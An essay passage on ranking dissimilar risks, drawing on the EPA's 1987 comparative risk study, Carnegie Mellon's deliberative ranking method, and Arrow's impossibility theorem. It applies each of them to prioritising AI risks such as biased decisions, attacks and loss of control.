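The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem when it had to compare cancer with damage to forests. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems and published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987). They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, effects on ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as damage to materials, and did not try to add the four kinds of harm together.

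The experts' order differed sharply from the public's, as measured by Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986.

| Problem | EPA experts | Public, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low risk | 1st |
| Chemical accidents | Medium to low risk | 3rd |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium risk | 4th |
| Indoor air pollution | High health risk | 10th |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High health risk | 11th |
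| Global warming | High ecological and welfare risk | 15th |

Lack of information explains part of the difference between the experts and the public. Few people had heard much about global warming, and in hindsight the experts were right to take it seriously. But the two groups were also answering different questions. The experts estimated total harm to the country, which was limited for waste sites because few people lived near one. The public seems to have also cared whether a danger was imposed on them and whether somebody was to blame. Saeri and colleagues found a milder version of this gap among AI experts, whose top concerns did not always match their severity ratings.

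When the experts ranked a problem low, that did not mean the agency could safely cut the programme that dealt with it. They rated only the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the controls worked. Similarly, if developers' safeguards effectively prevent AI from helping people make bioweapons, the remaining risk may look small, and a funder who therefore stops paying for the safeguards could increase the risk again.

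The EPA's actual priorities matched public opinion better than the experts' ranking. In 1989 its new head, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the ranking. Their report, *Reducing Risk* (EPA Science Advisory Board, 1990), praised the attempt but found serious faults. The list mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of exposed people because it followed the agency's laws and departments. It also left out habitat loss. One subcommittee doubted that the data allowed any accurate ranking of health risks.

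The board nevertheless recommended that the agency direct its efforts, and its budget where the law allowed, to the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. It also recommended giving ecological risk as much importance as risk to human health. This weighting is a value judgment, and the board was open about such judgments, writing that subjective values "always will — and should — influence the ranking". However, giving the two kinds of risk equal importance doesn't settle how much damaged wetland equals one case of cancer.

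Better rankings could have only a limited effect. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, identifies the obstacles as detailed statutes, political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. After the board's report, EPA Journal (1991) asked whether Congress and the agency should use comparative risk as their yardstick at all. People later used the 1987 report to argue for requiring cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections, though its rankings alone could not justify that requirement. Anyone who publishes a ranking of AI risks should expect others to use it for unintended purposes.

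### Giving a group the same descriptions

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more systematic way to compare unlike risks. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that most earlier rankings had described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had checked whether the results were reproducible. In their method, experts define the risks and describe each one on a summary sheet with the same headings. Members of the public or other groups then rank them. The team tried the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school.

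Participants rank the risks directly and also say how much each characteristic matters, such as the number of deaths or the quality of the evidence, so that the organisers can calculate a second ranking from these weights. Participants whose two rankings differ can look for the reason. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method with 218 risk managers and found that the two rankings agreed reasonably well. Participants' rankings were also similar to one another, even though they did not always agree about how much each characteristic mattered. People with different values can therefore sometimes agree on a ranking without first resolving those differences.

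For the invented example, the sheets might begin like this.

| | Biased decisions | Attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | Certain | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | 1 million people wrongly denied care | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
| Average harm over five years | 1 million denials | 20,000 deaths | 8 million deaths |
| Main evidence | Records of referrals | Few comparable cases | No past cases |

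The sheets report denials without having experts convert them into deaths, so the participants have to judge for themselves how the two compare and can explain their judgments to one another.

The method works less well when people don't believe the numbers. In 2012, three groups of Americans used it to rank ten threats to homeland security. Agreement within each group grew, but one group ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first and another ranked it sixth, largely because participants disagreed about how likely it was. Groups ranking AI extinction would probably differ for the same reason. Whoever writes the sheets also has a lot of influence, since a group that sees only the average harm may choose differently from one that also sees the worst case.

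### Why no voting rule solves the problem

A committee whose members still disagree after discussion could simply combine their lists by vote. Suppose it has three members.

- Ana counts every death equally and accepts the 0.1% forecast. Her order is loss of control, attack, biased decisions.
- Ben also counts every death equally but puts the chance of loss of control at 0.00005%. His order is attack, biased decisions, loss of control.
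- Chloe accepts 0.1% but puts the person with the most at stake first. Her order is biased decisions, loss of control, attack.

Ana and Chloe prefer work on loss of control to work on the attack. Ana and Ben prefer the attack to biased decisions. Ben and Chloe prefer biased decisions to loss of control. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the committee has no top priority even though each member's list is consistent.

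The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove every difficulty of this kind. With at least three options, no rule that turns people's ranked lists into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of lists.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
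- No single person's list always decides the result.

Committees usually give up the third condition, often without noticing. Suppose three members rank loss of control first, biased decisions second and the attack third, while two members rank biased decisions first, the attack second and loss of control third. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, biased decisions win by seven points to six. If the committee removes the attack from the list, loss of control beats biased decisions by three votes to two, even though no one has changed their mind about either problem.

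Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of each list. A committee can avoid it by having members state how much worse one harm is than another and then averaging the answers. The members then need a common unit for denied referrals and deaths, and must decide whether someone who gives extreme answers should affect the average more than the others. A committee that prefers to vote on ranked lists should at least agree on which problems to list, and how finely to divide them, before anyone sees the votes.
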